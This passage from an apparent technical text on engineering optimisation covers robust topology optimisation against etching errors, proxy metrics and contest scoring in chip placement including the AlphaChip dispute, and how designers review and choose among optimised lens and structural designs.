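Robustness may require giving up less nominal performance than these comparisons suggest. Isshiki, Sinclair and Kaneko (2006), in *Lens design*, searched for lenses with both good image quality and low sensitivity to manufacturing error. A lens problem has many separate solutions, and by moving among them they could often reduce sensitivity with little loss of image quality. In many cases they improved both, which was possible only because the first lens did not have the best available nominal performance. They write that once a designer has an acceptable lens, it often seems impossible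 to make it less sensitive without spoiling the image, as one would expect from small adjustments around a single solution.

Some cameras correct the image in software, and the designers optimise the lens and the software together. *Tolerance-Aware Deep Optics* (2025) does this in two stages, first with a perfect lens and then with random manufacturing errors. It scores the result of the camera's final task instead of the sharpness of the image, so an error that the software can correct lowers the score only slightly.

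### Eroded and dilated shapes

Structures and etched devices have a characteristic error of their own. If the acid acts for too long, every solid part comes out slightly thin, and if it acts too briefly, every part comes out slightly thick. Sigmund, in *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization* (2009), treats this as a worst-case problem. His program scores a thinned (eroded) and a thickened (dilated) version of each design, and improves whichever is worse. *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations in topology optimization* (2011) modified the method to use three versions, adding the intermediate shape that the engineer would send to the factory:

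$$\text{minimise } \max\{\,J_{\text{eroded}},\; J_{\text{intermediate}},\; J_{\text{dilated}}\,\}$$

All three come from the same filtered density, projected at different thresholds. Qian and Sigmund, in *Topological design of electromechanical actuators with robustness toward over- and under-etching*, use 0.75 for the eroded shape, 0.5 for the intermediate and 0.25 for the dilated. Here is what happens to a thick bar and a thin one:

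| Filtered density across the bar | Dilated | Intermediate | Eroded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 5 cells | 3 cells | 1 cell |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 3 cells | 1 cell | nothing |

If the thin bar is a hinge that holds a device together, the eroded version falls apart and scores very badly. The optimiser then has to thicken the hinge or find a design that works without it, even though nobody has written a rule about hinges.

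Qian and Sigmund designed a tiny actuator that moves when a voltage pulls its parts together. When the optimisation did not score all three shapes, the design had hinges that joined at a single corner, and gaps one cell wide (0.33 µm) across which the voltage changed by 50 volts. The simulation is unreliable at both the hinges and the gaps. Widening the filter from 6.3 to 8.4 cells did not remove them, but scoring all three shapes did.

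The performance lost by designing for the worst case varies between problems. In the examples of Lazarov and colleagues, the L-shaped bracket has a compliance of 149.5 when they optimise only the intermediate shape and 151.0, or 1 per cent more, when they optimise for the worst case. The eroded bracket is much less stiff, at 182.8. For the gripper, the movement of the jaws drops by 11 per cent, from 1.02 to 0.91, but the fragile hinges disappear. The eroded and dilated grippers both score 0.85. Such ties are common in worst-case optimisation because the search keeps improving the worse case until it matches the other, which is also why the buckling loads of a naively optimised panel end up equal. The tie does not cause the harm here that it does in the panel, because the two cases are alternative manufacturing outcomes and one cannot trigger the other.

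Scoring three shapes can take three times as many simulations as scoring one, but engineers can sometimes avoid this. Removing material never makes a structure stiffer, so if the objective is stiffness, the eroded shape is always the worst. The program can then simulate only that shape, while capping the weight of the dilated one. For grippers and similar devices, the worst shape has always been either the eroded or the dilated one, so Lazarov and colleagues leave out the intermediate and save about a third of the time. *Constrained Allen-Cahn phase-field topology optimization of flexoelectric devices* (2026), however, deals with materials that turn uneven strain into voltage, and its method has to simulate all three shapes to find the worst.

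In 2016 Lazarov and colleagues wrote that industry had not yet adopted the approach, mainly because of the computing time. *Length scale control for level set-based topology optimization through spread skeletons* (Hermann and Noël, 2026) describes it as common in practice despite the computing time it needs.

An alternative that takes less computation is to penalise a design's weakest spots. For each cell, the program has already calculated how much the score would change if that cell contained slightly more or less material. *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (Wang, Aage and Sigmund, 2026) adds the largest of these values, multiplied by a weight κ, to the objective. To a first approximation, this penalty equals the most damage that could be done by adding or removing material equal to a fraction κ of the design region, because the worst case puts the whole amount in the most sensitive cell.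 If the three most sensitive cells have values of 10, 3 and 2 and κ is 0.01, the damage and the penalty are both 0.1. An engineer can therefore choose κ by deciding how much misplaced material the design should withstand, whereas most penalty weights have no such interpretation. The method needs only two extra calculations per step, both of which reuse the existing model of the structure. In an earlier comparison by Sigmund, it made flexible mechanisms much more robust than ordinary optimisation did, although the three-shape method did somewhat better, especially when the erosion was severe.

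### Average or worst case

A worst-case score needs only a range for each error, so it is useful when nobody knows how often each error occurs. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* argues that worst-case designs are often too pessimistic, because they give up everyday performance to guard against something unlikely. If the factory has good records, an engineer can use probabilities instead. A common method, described by Lazarov and colleagues, is to minimise the score's average plus κ times its standard deviation, where κ now sets how heavily variation is penalised.

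They point out that this formula can give a better score to a design that always performs worse. Suppose design A always has a blur of 10, while design B has a blur of 2 half the time and 8 the other half. Design B is better every time. Its average is 5 and its standard deviation is 3, so with κ = 2 it scores 5 + 6 = 11. Design A has no variation and scores 10, so the optimiser chooses A.

Either kind of score also depends on which errors the program samples. Lazarov and colleagues warn that with too few samples, the optimiser often tunes the design to those particular errors, and the design may perform poorly for errors in between. An engineer can catch this by testing the finished design on errors the optimiser did not use.

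### Errors that nobody listed

Adding more samples does not account for a kind of error that none of them include. The eroded and dilated shapes represent a process that removes too much or too little material by the same amount everywhere. Real errors can vary from place to place, and *Robust topology optimization accounting for spatially varying manufacturing errors* (Schevenels, Lazarov and Sigmund, 2011) extended the method to include them. For stiff structures and flexible mechanisms, Lazarov and colleagues report that designs which allow only for uniform errors perform about as well. For devices that guide waves, however, they cite work in which uneven errors severely changed the best layout. An engineer who moved from brackets to waveguides and still modelled only uniform errors could not detect the omission from the objective score.

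Ferrari and Sigmund's columns failed for the same reason. The optimiser had a buckling requirement, but it described a perfectly straight column under a perfectly vertical load. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that in fast methods like theirs, the measure of robustness depends on which errors the engineer chose to describe and how she described them.

An as-built score replaces a long list of tacit preferences about shape with a shorter list of things that can go wrong. This shorter list is usually easier to write, because a factory can measure its own errors and a designer can ask for the records. But someone still has to think of each entry. Thibault and colleagues' tolerances cover the glass, the surfaces, and the thickness and position of every element. They do not include temperature, which changes the size and refractive index of the glass, so an optimiser that used them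 would not score a lens higher for staying sharp in cold weather.

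## Stand-in measures and final tests in chip layout

Lens designers use quick substitutes for a tolerance analysis because the full analysis can make each candidate a hundred times slower to score. Chip designers need substitutes even more, because testing whether a layout works means placing up to millions of small logic cells around the macros, drawing every wire and calculating when each signal arrives. The software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, according to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021). At that rate, a year of tests run one after another would cover about 120 layouts. By comparison, the annealing program in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) tries about 48 million moves in each of 80 parallel searches to arrange a processor's 133 macros.

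Engineers therefore save the full test for a few finished layouts.

### What half-perimeter wirelength leaves out

The usual proxy, half-perimeter wirelength, adds up half the perimeter of the box around each net's pins. Because wires on a chip run only horizontally and vertically, the half-perimeter equals the shortest possible wire length for a net with two or three pins. For example, pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) have a half-perimeter of 7, and 7 units of wire join them if the branches meet at (2, 1). With more pins, the half-perimeter can be too low. Four pins at the corners of a unit square have a half-perimeter of 2 but need 3 units of wire. In *Congestion Reduction During Placement Based on Integer Programming*, Yang, Kastner and Sarrafzadeh correct for this with a factor that rises from 1 for nets with two or three pins to 2.79 for nets with 50.

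A more serious problem is that the proxy treats each net as if it were the only one on the chip. Routers, the programs that plan the wires, divide the chip into tiles, and only a limited number of wires can cross the edge between two tiles. If each edge has room for eight wires, and 12 cells in one tile each connect to a cell in the tile to the right, four of the wires don't fit. They have to go up a tile, across and back down, which makes them three tiles long instead of one. A designer could move those four pairs of cells up a tile. If each pair also has one connection to a cell that stays in place, this adds four short vertical wires.

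| | Packed | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | 12 | 16 |
| Wires that need the crowded edge | 12 | 8 |
| Actual length of wire | 20 | 16 |

Half-perimeter wirelength ignores congestion, so an optimiser that minimises it can pick a tightly packed layout that needs more wire than a looser one. The extra wire comes from detours around full edges of the routing grid. If the neighbouring edges are also full, the wires cannot be routed and the chip cannot be built.

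Yang and colleagues showed in 2001 that crowding can fall substantially while the proxy, half-perimeter wirelength, barely changes. They took layouts of ten circuits from a program that minimised wirelength, and swapped cells in and around the crowded areas. The overflow, which is the number of wires that exceed the room available, added up over all the edges, fell on every circuit. It fell by 26 per cent in total, and on one circuit it fell from 251 to zero. The half-perimeter wirelength never changed by more than about 1 per cent. They conclude that it is no longer a good measure of routability once a layout is nearly finished, although they accept that wirelength and crowding are related across the chip as a whole.

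### Ten years of placement contests

Researchers compare placement programs in public contests, many of them at the International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD). Between 2005 and 2015, the organisers added one requirement after another to the scoring.

In a 2005 contest, nine placement programs competed on half-perimeter wirelength alone. The trade newspaper EE Times objected that the contest had ignored routability, a key concern for commercial tools. The organisers quote this criticism in their slides for the next contest, *The ISPD 2006 Placement Contest and Benchmark Suite* (Nam, Alpert and Villarrubia), and concede that the test circuits had a lot of free space.

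The 2006 contest added density and running time:

$$\text{score} = \text{wirelength} \times (1 + \text{overflow factor} + \text{runtime factor})$$

Overflow here means an excess of cells rather than wires. The organisers laid a grid over the chip and set a density target for each circuit, between 50 and 90 per cent. For example, if a grid square has 100 units of free space and a target of 50 per cent, 70 units of cells exceed the target by 20. The program FastPlace produced wirelengths averaging 18 per cent above the best and had a density penalty of 22 per cent. Dragon had almost no density penalty, but its wirelengths averaged 33 per cent above the best. Kraftwerk won because of its speed and would have come third without the runtime factor.

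Nam and colleagues describe the density target as an indirect way to address routability. The target leaves space between cells, but too many wires can still pass through a half-empty square.

The 2011 contest therefore used a router. In *ISPD 2011 Routability-Driven Placement Contest*, Viswanathan calls the choice of router a "contest within a contest". The organisers tried five academic routers on layouts with different amounts of crowding and calibrated them against an in-house tool. The main score was total wire overflow, with each excess wire weighted by its width and spacing. The weighting matters because wires on the upper layers are thicker. Under the ISPD (2011) rules, an edge with room for 40 wires on a lower layer might hold only ten on an upper one.

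The organisers of a 2012 contest at the Design Automation Conference were still dissatisfied with how researchers measured crowding. *The DAC 2012 routability-driven placement contest and benchmark suite* presents a new measure, which the contest combined with wirelength and running time.

The ISPD 2011 and DAC 2012 placement contests both used a global router, which decides only which tiles each wire will cross. A detailed router then has to draw the wires with legal widths and gaps. In *Case Study for Placement Solutions in ISPD11 and DAC12 Routability-Driven Placement Contests*, Liu, Koh and Li put the top four programs' layouts from both years through a commercial-style detailed routing test, after adjusting the circuits so that the router could handle them. The running times they list range from 6 to 21 hours per design.

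The 2011 ranking held up fairly well, with only second and third place changing, but the 2012 ranking did not. Under the contest's score, the winner, NTUplace, had an average rank of 1.1 and the last of the four programs averaged 3.8, but when ranked by routing violations, all four averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. On one circuit, NTUplace had the best contest score but 725,813 violations, while the program in third place had 876.

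Liu and colleagues explain that all four programs had become good at avoiding crowding between tiles, so their results now differed mainly because of wiring at a smaller scale. Ranking the programs by the amount of local wiring gave the exact reverse of the contest ranking. Most violations occurred near obstacles, often because a program had put cells in a narrow gap or too close to a blocked area.

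They also compared the 2011 and 2012 versions of one program, Ripple, on the same eight circuits. According to a global router, the newer version almost eliminated overflow, cutting the total from 147,532 to 34. But the detailed router found 72 per cent more violations in total. Most of the increase came from one circuit, where violations rose from 179 to 78,519, although they fell on five of the other seven. The global router's results did not reveal this failure.

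The test circuits were part of the problem. *ISPD 2014 benchmarks with sub-45nm technology rules for detailed-routing-driven placement* (2014) explains that companies had removed important physical data from the circuits before releasing them, including pin shapes and many routing rules. The organisers added realistic but fictitious replacements and used a detailed router for the final evaluation.

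Some of the 2014 entries then packed areas of the chip completely full to shorten the wires. In *ISPD 2014 & 2015 Detailed Routing-Driven Placement Contests*, Bustany, Chinnery and colleagues report that they responded in 2015 by adding a maximum density. The 2015 score also counted how far cells had to move to reach legal positions, the length of the finished wires, and the number of violations D:

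$$12.475\,\bigl(\log_{10}(D + 100) - 2\bigr)$$

A layout with 100 violations gets about 4 penalty points, one with 1,000 gets 13 and one with 10,000 gets 25. A layout with more than 10,000 violations, or with certain other failures, gets the maximum total penalty of 50. The winning team still left three of the 20 circuits unroutable, and no team produced a routable layout for one circuit whose cells had to fit into a region split into separate pieces.

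None of these scores included timing, the question of whether signals arrive soon enough for the chip to run at its intended speed.

### Routing during placement

After the 2011 contest, one of the teams published a program that runs a router while it is still placing cells. Kim, Hu and colleagues, in *A SimPLR Method for Routability-driven Placement*, describe the following procedure:

1. An ordinary placement program pulls connected cells together and spreads them out until it has a rough layout.
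2. A fast global router plans a path for every wire. It allows for the widths of wires on different layers and for obstacles. If an edge has room for ten wires and an obstacle blocks a fifth of it, for example, the router counts eight.
3. The program finds every tile where the wires need more room than there is, and pretends that the cells there are wider than they are.
4. It adjusts the target density, the share of the available space that cells may fill.
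5. It runs several more rounds of placement, which move the enlarged cells apart, and calls the router again.
6. It stops when overflow has almost stopped improving or is below 1 per cent of capacity, or after 60 rounds of placement. A final stage swaps individual cells, but avoids swaps that would worsen crowding.

The new width of a cell in step 3 is

$$\max\,(w + 1,\;\; 1 + \theta \, \Lambda \, C \, d)$$

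where w is its current width, Λ is the number of times it has already been in a crowded tile, C is the wiring needed there divided by the wiring available, and d is the number of its pins that connect to wires. The factor θ is larger for circuits that are harder to route. Take a cell of width 4 with five connected pins in a tile where C is 1.5, and suppose θ is 1. The first time, Λ is zero and the cell grows only to 5. If C and θ are the same the next time, Λ is 1 and the cell grows to 8.5. The extra width reserves empty space around the real cell, and wires can use the room above it.

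Enlarging cells alone would tend to spread out the whole layout and lengthen the wires. To counter this, step 4 raises the target density by an extra percentage point whenever the router measures an increase in wire length, so cells in uncrowded areas can move closer together.

Kim and colleagues tested SimPLR on the eight contest circuits. Adding the router to the placement program reduced average overflow by a factor of 3.8, and on one circuit overflow fell from about 2 million to 181,000. The wires were about 4 per cent longer, and the program took twice as long. SimPLR also had less overflow on every circuit than the best contest entry for that circuit. When the contest's router had 24 hours instead of 15 minutes, it completed four of SimPLR's layouts without overflow, compared with two of the layouts from the best contest entries. SimPLR had used a different router during placement,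 so its results did not come simply from fitting the layouts to the contest's router.

Half-perimeter wirelength is an incomplete measure of routability, but the SimPLR paper warns against moving too far from it, because longer wires take up more room and eventually cause crowding themselves. This may have happened on the circuit superblue10, where SimPLR's wires were 2 per cent longer than the plain program's and its overflow was 22 per cent higher.

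### Google's placement program

SimPLR arranges the small logic cells on a chip. Google's researchers worked on the earlier and less automated job of placing the macros. Mirhoseini and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that choices that led to a higher reward become more likely. The network places the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional method then places the remaining cells in clusters, and the program calculates the reward:

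$$R = -\,\text{wirelength} - \lambda \times \text{congestion} - \gamma \times \text{density}$$

Congestion is an estimate of how crowded the wires will be. Both λ and γ were 0.01. The proxy cost, which the network learns to minimise, is this sum with its sign reversed. It contains no term for timing or power.

Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the network on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips and then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours. They used commercial software to compare its layouts of five blocks with those of human engineers and of RePlAce, an academic program. The network's layouts had the smallest worst-case delay on all five blocks, although the reward did not measure delay. But when they added up the lateness of all the late signals, the network's layouts did better than the engineers' on two blocks and worse on three.

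### The dispute over the results

Igor Markov, one of SimPLR's designers, disputed the findings in *The False Dawn* (2023), arguing that the *Nature* paper withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. He cited two other evaluations, one of them an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, in which the method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. In September 2023, *Nature* added a note saying it was investigating.

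The journal removed the note a year later and published an addendum by the original authors. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, say that the investigation included a second round of peer review and found entirely in their favour. They point out that Markov was a co-author of the other evaluation he cited, and that he works for a company whose tools compete with theirs. They also have several technical objections to the first study by Cheng and colleagues:

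- It did not train the network on other chips first, which removed the method's main advantage.
- It used 26 processes to gather experience, compared with 512 in the *Nature* paper, and half as many graphics processors.
- It stopped some training runs before they had finished improving.
- It used 45 and 12 nanometre manufacturing technology, which has different wiring problems from Google's chips.

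Google's other main evidence is that it uses the method, which it now calls AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips, plus seven in a general-purpose processor. They also describe a blind comparison on 20 blocks in 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts by their final measurements. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties.

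A layout in a manufactured chip has passed the final tests, so the production record is good evidence that AlphaChip can produce usable layouts. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives, because outsiders cannot repeat the comparisons on Google's private designs. Licence terms also prevent Google from publishing its comparison with the commercial programs.

Cheng and colleagues designed their new study to answer the objections. They started from the trained network Google had released with the addendum, gathered experience with 256 processes, trained for twice as long and added 7 nanometre designs. On the one 7 nanometre design Google has made public, their AlphaChip runs achieved a slightly better proxy cost than Google's own published run (0.761 compared with 0.787), which suggests they used the method correctly. Simulated annealing did better than both, at 0.750.

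They then ran full tests on three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing had a better proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter final wires in seven, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in six. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. AlphaChip also needed far more computing, taking about 21,500 processor-hours for one design, compared with 900 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial program.

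As of late 2026, the published evidence does not settle the dispute. Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results. Their study answers most of the objections to the earlier one, but its 7 nanometre tests use Google's one public design and an academic version of the technology. AlphaChip could therefore still do better on the private blocks Google developed it for.

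### How well the proxy predicts the final tests

The two sides agree more closely on the proxy cost. Goldie and colleagues accept that the first study found only a weak correlation between it and the final measurements, though they stress that the correlation was mostly positive. In the new study, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one processor, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and ran the full test on each. They report Kendall's rank correlation across the 435 possible pairs of layouts. This is the share of pairs in which the layout with the lower proxy cost also does better in the final test, minus the share in which it does worse.

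| Final measurement | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order (ignoring ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of finished wires | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total lateness of signals | 0.09 | 55% |
| Area of logic cells | 0.06 | 53% |
| Lateness of the worst signal | 0.05 | 53% |

If the proxy were unrelated to a measurement, the correlation across 30 layouts would fall between about −0.25 and 0.25 95% of the time. The correlations with wire length and power are therefore probably real. The other three are indistinguishable from zero, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship.

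These figures describe only layouts that were already good. Suppose a layout's final score equals its proxy cost plus a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2. A layout with a proxy cost of 1 will always beat one with a cost of 3. But if two layouts have costs of 0.93 and 0.95, the random part will largely decide which is better. A proxy can therefore be useful for rejecting bad layouts but almost useless for choosing among good ones. The search may still have improved the layouts by reducing the proxy cost from its starting value, despite the low correlations.

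The correlation study shows that further small reductions in the stand-in measure are unlikely to improve timing much. On the processor tested, annealing scored 0.928, the pre-trained AlphaChip 0.950 and an AlphaChip trained from scratch 0.965. All three scores are within the range the study covered, so the differences between them are very weak evidence of which layout has the best timing.

Goldie and colleagues had objected that the first correlation study tested a single design in an old technology and used a cut-off of 0.9 that excluded most of the layouts. They also suggested adjusting the weights on congestion and density for that technology, and noted that another research group had found that similar proxies correlate with final results. They argue that weak proxies can still be useful, since language models learn from the noisy task of predicting the next word. The new study uses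 a more modern technology, but it again covers one design and only low-cost layouts.

The restricted range doesn't explain everything, however. The proxy can also be misleading when costs differ widely, if the layouts come from different methods. One of the clearest examples in the new study is a processor called BlackParrot, in 45 nanometre technology:

| Method | Proxy cost | Finished wires | Total lateness |
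|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 1,203 ns |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

The human expert's layout has the worst proxy cost but the best timing, and annealing shows the reverse. The human layout had a higher proxy cost than AlphaChip's in all nine cases, yet in six of them its total lateness was the lowest of any method or tied for the lowest. The experts presumably considered things the proxy does not measure, such as which signals were likely to be late.

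Running the full test on several layouts can reveal better ones that the proxy ranks lower. Cheng and colleagues ran their annealing program ten times on the processor from the correlation study, changing only the random numbers. The proxy costs ranged from 0.912 to 0.943. The layout with the lowest cost had a total lateness of 96 nanoseconds, while one with a cost of 0.923 had 37. An engineer choosing by proxy cost alone would have missed the better layout, but could have found it by running the full test on all ten.

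## Designer review and the choice among many candidates

Some design faults go unmeasured until someone looks at the drawing and objects. Engineers therefore treat the first result of an optimisation as a draft. When a designer finds a reason to reject it, she adds that reason to the problem formulation, as a new term in the objective function or a new constraint, and runs the optimiser again.

### A zoom lens in half a day

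In *The Ascendency of Numerical Methods in Lens Design*, Dilworth (2018) describes this cycle for a zoom lens whose longest focal length is 30 times its shortest. He gave his program no starting design. The program gives each element a weak positive or negative power, tries every combination and optimises the promising ones. With 11 elements there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and the search took about 26 minutes. The resulting lens was tolerably sharp at the seven zoom positions he had asked for. Dilworth then examined it at 100 positions and began revising it.

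| What he found | What he changed |
|---|---|
| Poor performance across the full zoom range, and elements that overlapped in one place | Scored 15 zoom positions instead of seven |
| Elements too thin at the centre or edge, and too little space between the moving groups | Tightened the terms for thickness and clearance |
| Eleven elements did not seem to be enough | Had the program find the best place for another |
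| The largest remaining term in the merit function was a one-inch limit on thickness | Relaxed the limit, added a rule relating thickness to diameter, and inserted one more element |

The last revision loosened the one-inch thickness limit, which the search program adds by default. The front element of this lens is large and needs enough power to correct the colours, which makes it thick. Review can therefore reveal a written rule that doesn't fit the job, as well as a missing one.

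Dilworth, who sells the software, estimates the whole job at half a day, compared with days or weeks for preliminary layout by older methods. He says the designer's skill is still needed when new problems appear and she has to modify the merit function. If the revisions fail, she can try one of the other ten configurations that the search returned.

Designers can also write down likely objections before the first run. McClelland, in *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, does this for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who use commercial software to generate brackets and frames. The engineer draws regions where material must stay and regions that must remain empty. Many of McClelland's rules are things that a mechanic would take for granted. For example, the engineer has to mark every bolt hole as an empty region, or the software will probably close it. The empty region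 around the bolt head should be 0.14 inches wider than the washer, to allow for a 0.125-inch cutting tool and a position error of 0.014 inches. Other empty regions leave room for a tool or keep a light beam clear. An engineer who forgets one has to correct the model and run it again.

A reviewer may object to only one part of a design. *TO-Agents* (2026) describes interactive topology optimisation in which the user inspects a preliminary structure, identifies the regions that concern her and changes the feature sizes required there. In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025), reviewers accept or reject generated structures without having to state a rule, and a classifier trained on their answers steers later designs away from the kinds they rejected. But the faults it targets include floating pieces, which a program could also detect directly.

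### The non-specialist and the expert

Brixner wanted engineers to be able to work without a lens specialist's guidance, because the person designing an instrument is often the only one who knows its mechanical, electronic and optical details. Someone still had to review the work of the 1962 Los Alamos program, and Brixner gave that job to the instrument's designer.

He told her to let the program vary the curvatures first, then some of the air gaps, then all of them, and finally the glass thicknesses. If a variable began to produce an unbuildable lens, she fixed it at a tolerable value and continued with the others. She might free it later. Fixing a variable is a blunter correction than limiting it, because it also rules out other acceptable values.

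A typical run lasted five minutes, and the designer then studied the printout and planned the next run. In Brixner's worked example, a small lens made of two cemented pairs, the program reduced the score from 905 to 25 while varying only the four surfaces between glass and air. The complete series of runs took 15 minutes of computer time.

Brixner also describes a harder job, a zoom lens for filming explosions through a four-inch port in a concrete bunker. Three patented designs gave inadequate images. His group then had the program optimise systems with three, four and more elements, and picked the simplest one that was sharp enough, which had five. The merit function did not include simplicity, but the group could still select for it by comparing the results.

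Most optimisers of the following decades started from a lens that the designer supplied. Forbes and Jones, in *Global Optimization In Lens Design*, say that such programs mainly polish the designer's original system. This limits what the programs can find, but the finished lens usually resembles the one she chose, so it also reflects preferences that nobody wrote down. A global search looks for good designs far from the starting point, which removes much of that influence.

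Betensky (1993), in *Postmodern lens design*, found global optimisation, as it then existed, unsatisfactory for commercial lenses. He thought the designer needed to stay involved in the work and not be "divorced from" it. His alternative starts with a simple layout and applies small structural changes that have almost no optical power at first. A genetic algorithm then selects and combines the changes that lead to better lenses after optimisation. According to Betensky, this lets designers understand a lens in terms of how it corrects its defects. A designer who knows what each part is for can better say what should change.

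Brixner worried that the lens specialist might not know what the instrument needs, and Betensky worried that the instrument's designer might not know why a lens works. A program that returns one finished lens does little to help either the specialist or the designer.

### Choosing from a list

If a program returns many good designs, the designer can apply her unwritten preferences when she chooses among them. Kuper and Harris give this as a reason for having their Global Synthesis software return many designs. With a single solution, they write, a designer may never learn of other forms with desirable properties "not represented in the problem statement". Their program also draws each solution as it finds it, so the designer can stop a run she set up wrongly.

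They tested it on a patented wide-angle lens for making maps, which had 59 variables. A ten-minute run on an ordinary computer of the time produced 53 alternative forms, 19 of them with scores within a factor of ten of the best. The best form had an average blur about 2.5 times smaller than that of the patented lens after ordinary optimisation. Kuper and Harris then did the work a designer would do before production, including fitting real glasses and checking tolerances. The new lens still had twice the resolution and weighed two-thirds as much.

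For a patented camera lens with 36 variables, the researchers ran the search from ten starting points and found 41 distinct forms whose scores were less than twice that of the optimised patent. The patented form came third, and the researchers thought the top form also looked easier to manufacture. The fourth matched the patent's performance with a different arrangement at the front, so a designer could choose between those two on other grounds. However, a designer who ran the program once for half an hour would have seen, on average, only about 60 per cent of the 41 forms.

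A much longer list comes from *Lens-descriptor guided evolutionary algorithm for optimization of complex optical systems*. Its method defines a lens type by the glass in each element and by whether each surface curves one way or the other. The test case was a six-element camera lens with 24 variables. The search works as follows:

1. The program picks 50 lens types at random.
2. Within each type, it searches for as many separate local optima as it can find, changing only the curvatures and distances.
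3. It ranks the types by their best lens, and makes the glasses and curvature directions of the leading types more likely in the next round.
4. It repeats this for 15 rounds.

Each round took about four and a half minutes, so a run took about an hour on up to 100 processor threads. Over five runs, the method returned an average of 14,741 candidates across 636 types. A standard evolutionary search with the same number of evaluations found about 400, and only 181 of those scored at least as well as the worst candidate from the new method. The standard search also took more than 50 hours, mainly because it did not run in parallel.

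These counts overstate the choice. Two lenses of the same shape count as different types if a single element uses a different glass from the catalogue of 120. The scores also range from 0.0007 to 2.0 before final refinement. Since the score is roughly the square of the blur, the worst candidates are about 50 times as blurred as the best. After refinement, the best candidate scored 0.0003 and had about twice the blur of a tuned reference lens, which scored 0.00007. The paper presents the results as starting points and argues that variety helps with matters designers cannot reliably include in the optimisation, such as glass availability or an unknown structural constraint.

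Nobody will look at all 14,741 lenses. At one minute each, that would take more than six working weeks, while the search took an hour. Looking at only the best lens of each type would still take over ten hours. A designer therefore has to sort the lenses by some score and look at the top of the list, and a lens with a good quality that the score doesn't measure may be far down.

### Trade-off curves

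Another way to shorten the list is to keep only the best compromises between two scores. De Albuquerque, Liao and colleagues did this for image quality and sensitivity to manufacturing errors in *A multi-objective approach in the optimization of optical systems*. A design is dominated, and dropped from the list, if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, a curve along which a designer can improve one score only by worsening the other.

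The usual alternative is to add the two scores with a weight, which the designer has to choose before she sees what is available. A weighted sum can also miss good compromises altogether. Take three lenses, with lower numbers better:

| Lens | Blur | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 9 |
| Q | 5 | 6.5 |
| R | 8 | 2 |

None of these dominates another. With a weight w on sensitivity, Q beats P only if w is above 1.2 and beats R only if w is below 0.67, so no weight makes Q the winner. A designer who sees all three might well prefer it.

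De Albuquerque and colleagues designed a six-element telephoto lens with a focal length of 400 mm. They measured sensitivity by the angles at which a ray meets and leaves each surface, and used approximate formulas for both scores so the program could evaluate each lens quickly. They ran the search 75 times, evolving 250 lenses for 250 generations each time, which produced about 4.7 million lenses. The lenses along the resulting curve differed in basic arrangement. One began with a group of three separated elements, for example, while another consisted of three pairs.

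De Albuquerque and colleagues describe the designs as far from well corrected and suggest refining them with a local optimiser. They reviewed four of the lenses themselves and thought three were promising. They dismissed the fourth, from the low-sensitivity end of the curve, because of its poor image score and "strange architecture".

A Pareto front leaves the designer to decide how much sharpness to give up for a lens that is easier to build. But it can leave out designs that are better in ways neither score measures. If a lens is slightly worse than another on both scores but uses cheaper glass, the program discards it before anyone sees it. Adding cost as a third score would keep that lens, but it would also lengthen the list of designs to review.

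### Repairing a shape by hand

A designer who dislikes part of a result may redraw it. Lazarov and colleagues say that engineers often treat the output of topology optimisation as a concept, because its boundaries are vague and it needs further processing. They warn that correcting overhangs afterwards can in many cases "completely destroy the optimality" of the design, and the same warning applies to other changes.

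Under the usual power law, a bar of grey material with a density of 0.4 has 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, of the stiffness of a solid bar. A workshop can't make such a bar, so the engineer has to delete it or fill it in. If she deletes it, other members have to carry its load, and the optimiser did not size them for that. If she fills it in, the bar becomes two and a half times as heavy, which may put the design over its weight limit.

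*An automatic approach for generating parametric models from topology-optimization results* describes a cautious conversion program, designed to turn optimised shapes into parts that an ordinary milling machine can cut while preserving their stiffness. On average across two shapes, the largest displacement fell by 19.3 per cent but the mass rose by 45.2 per cent. The parts were therefore stiffer, but had roughly 15 per cent less stiffness per kilogram. A person converting the same shapes might do better or worse.

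An optimiser's work can still be useful after engineers redraw its design. Engineers designed ribs for the front edge of the Airbus A380's wing by turning an optimisation program's layout into parts that a factory could make. *Design of ribs in the leading edge of Airbus A380* (Kocvara, 2003) reports a weight saving of about 15 to 20 per cent over a traditional design.

Dilworth's way of revising the zoom lens avoids much of this problem, because the optimiser could adjust all the other surfaces to suit the thicker elements he asked for. An engineer who thickens a part by hand leaves the rest unchanged, so she needs at least to simulate the repaired design before comparing it with a conventional one.

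### How far to trust the reviewer

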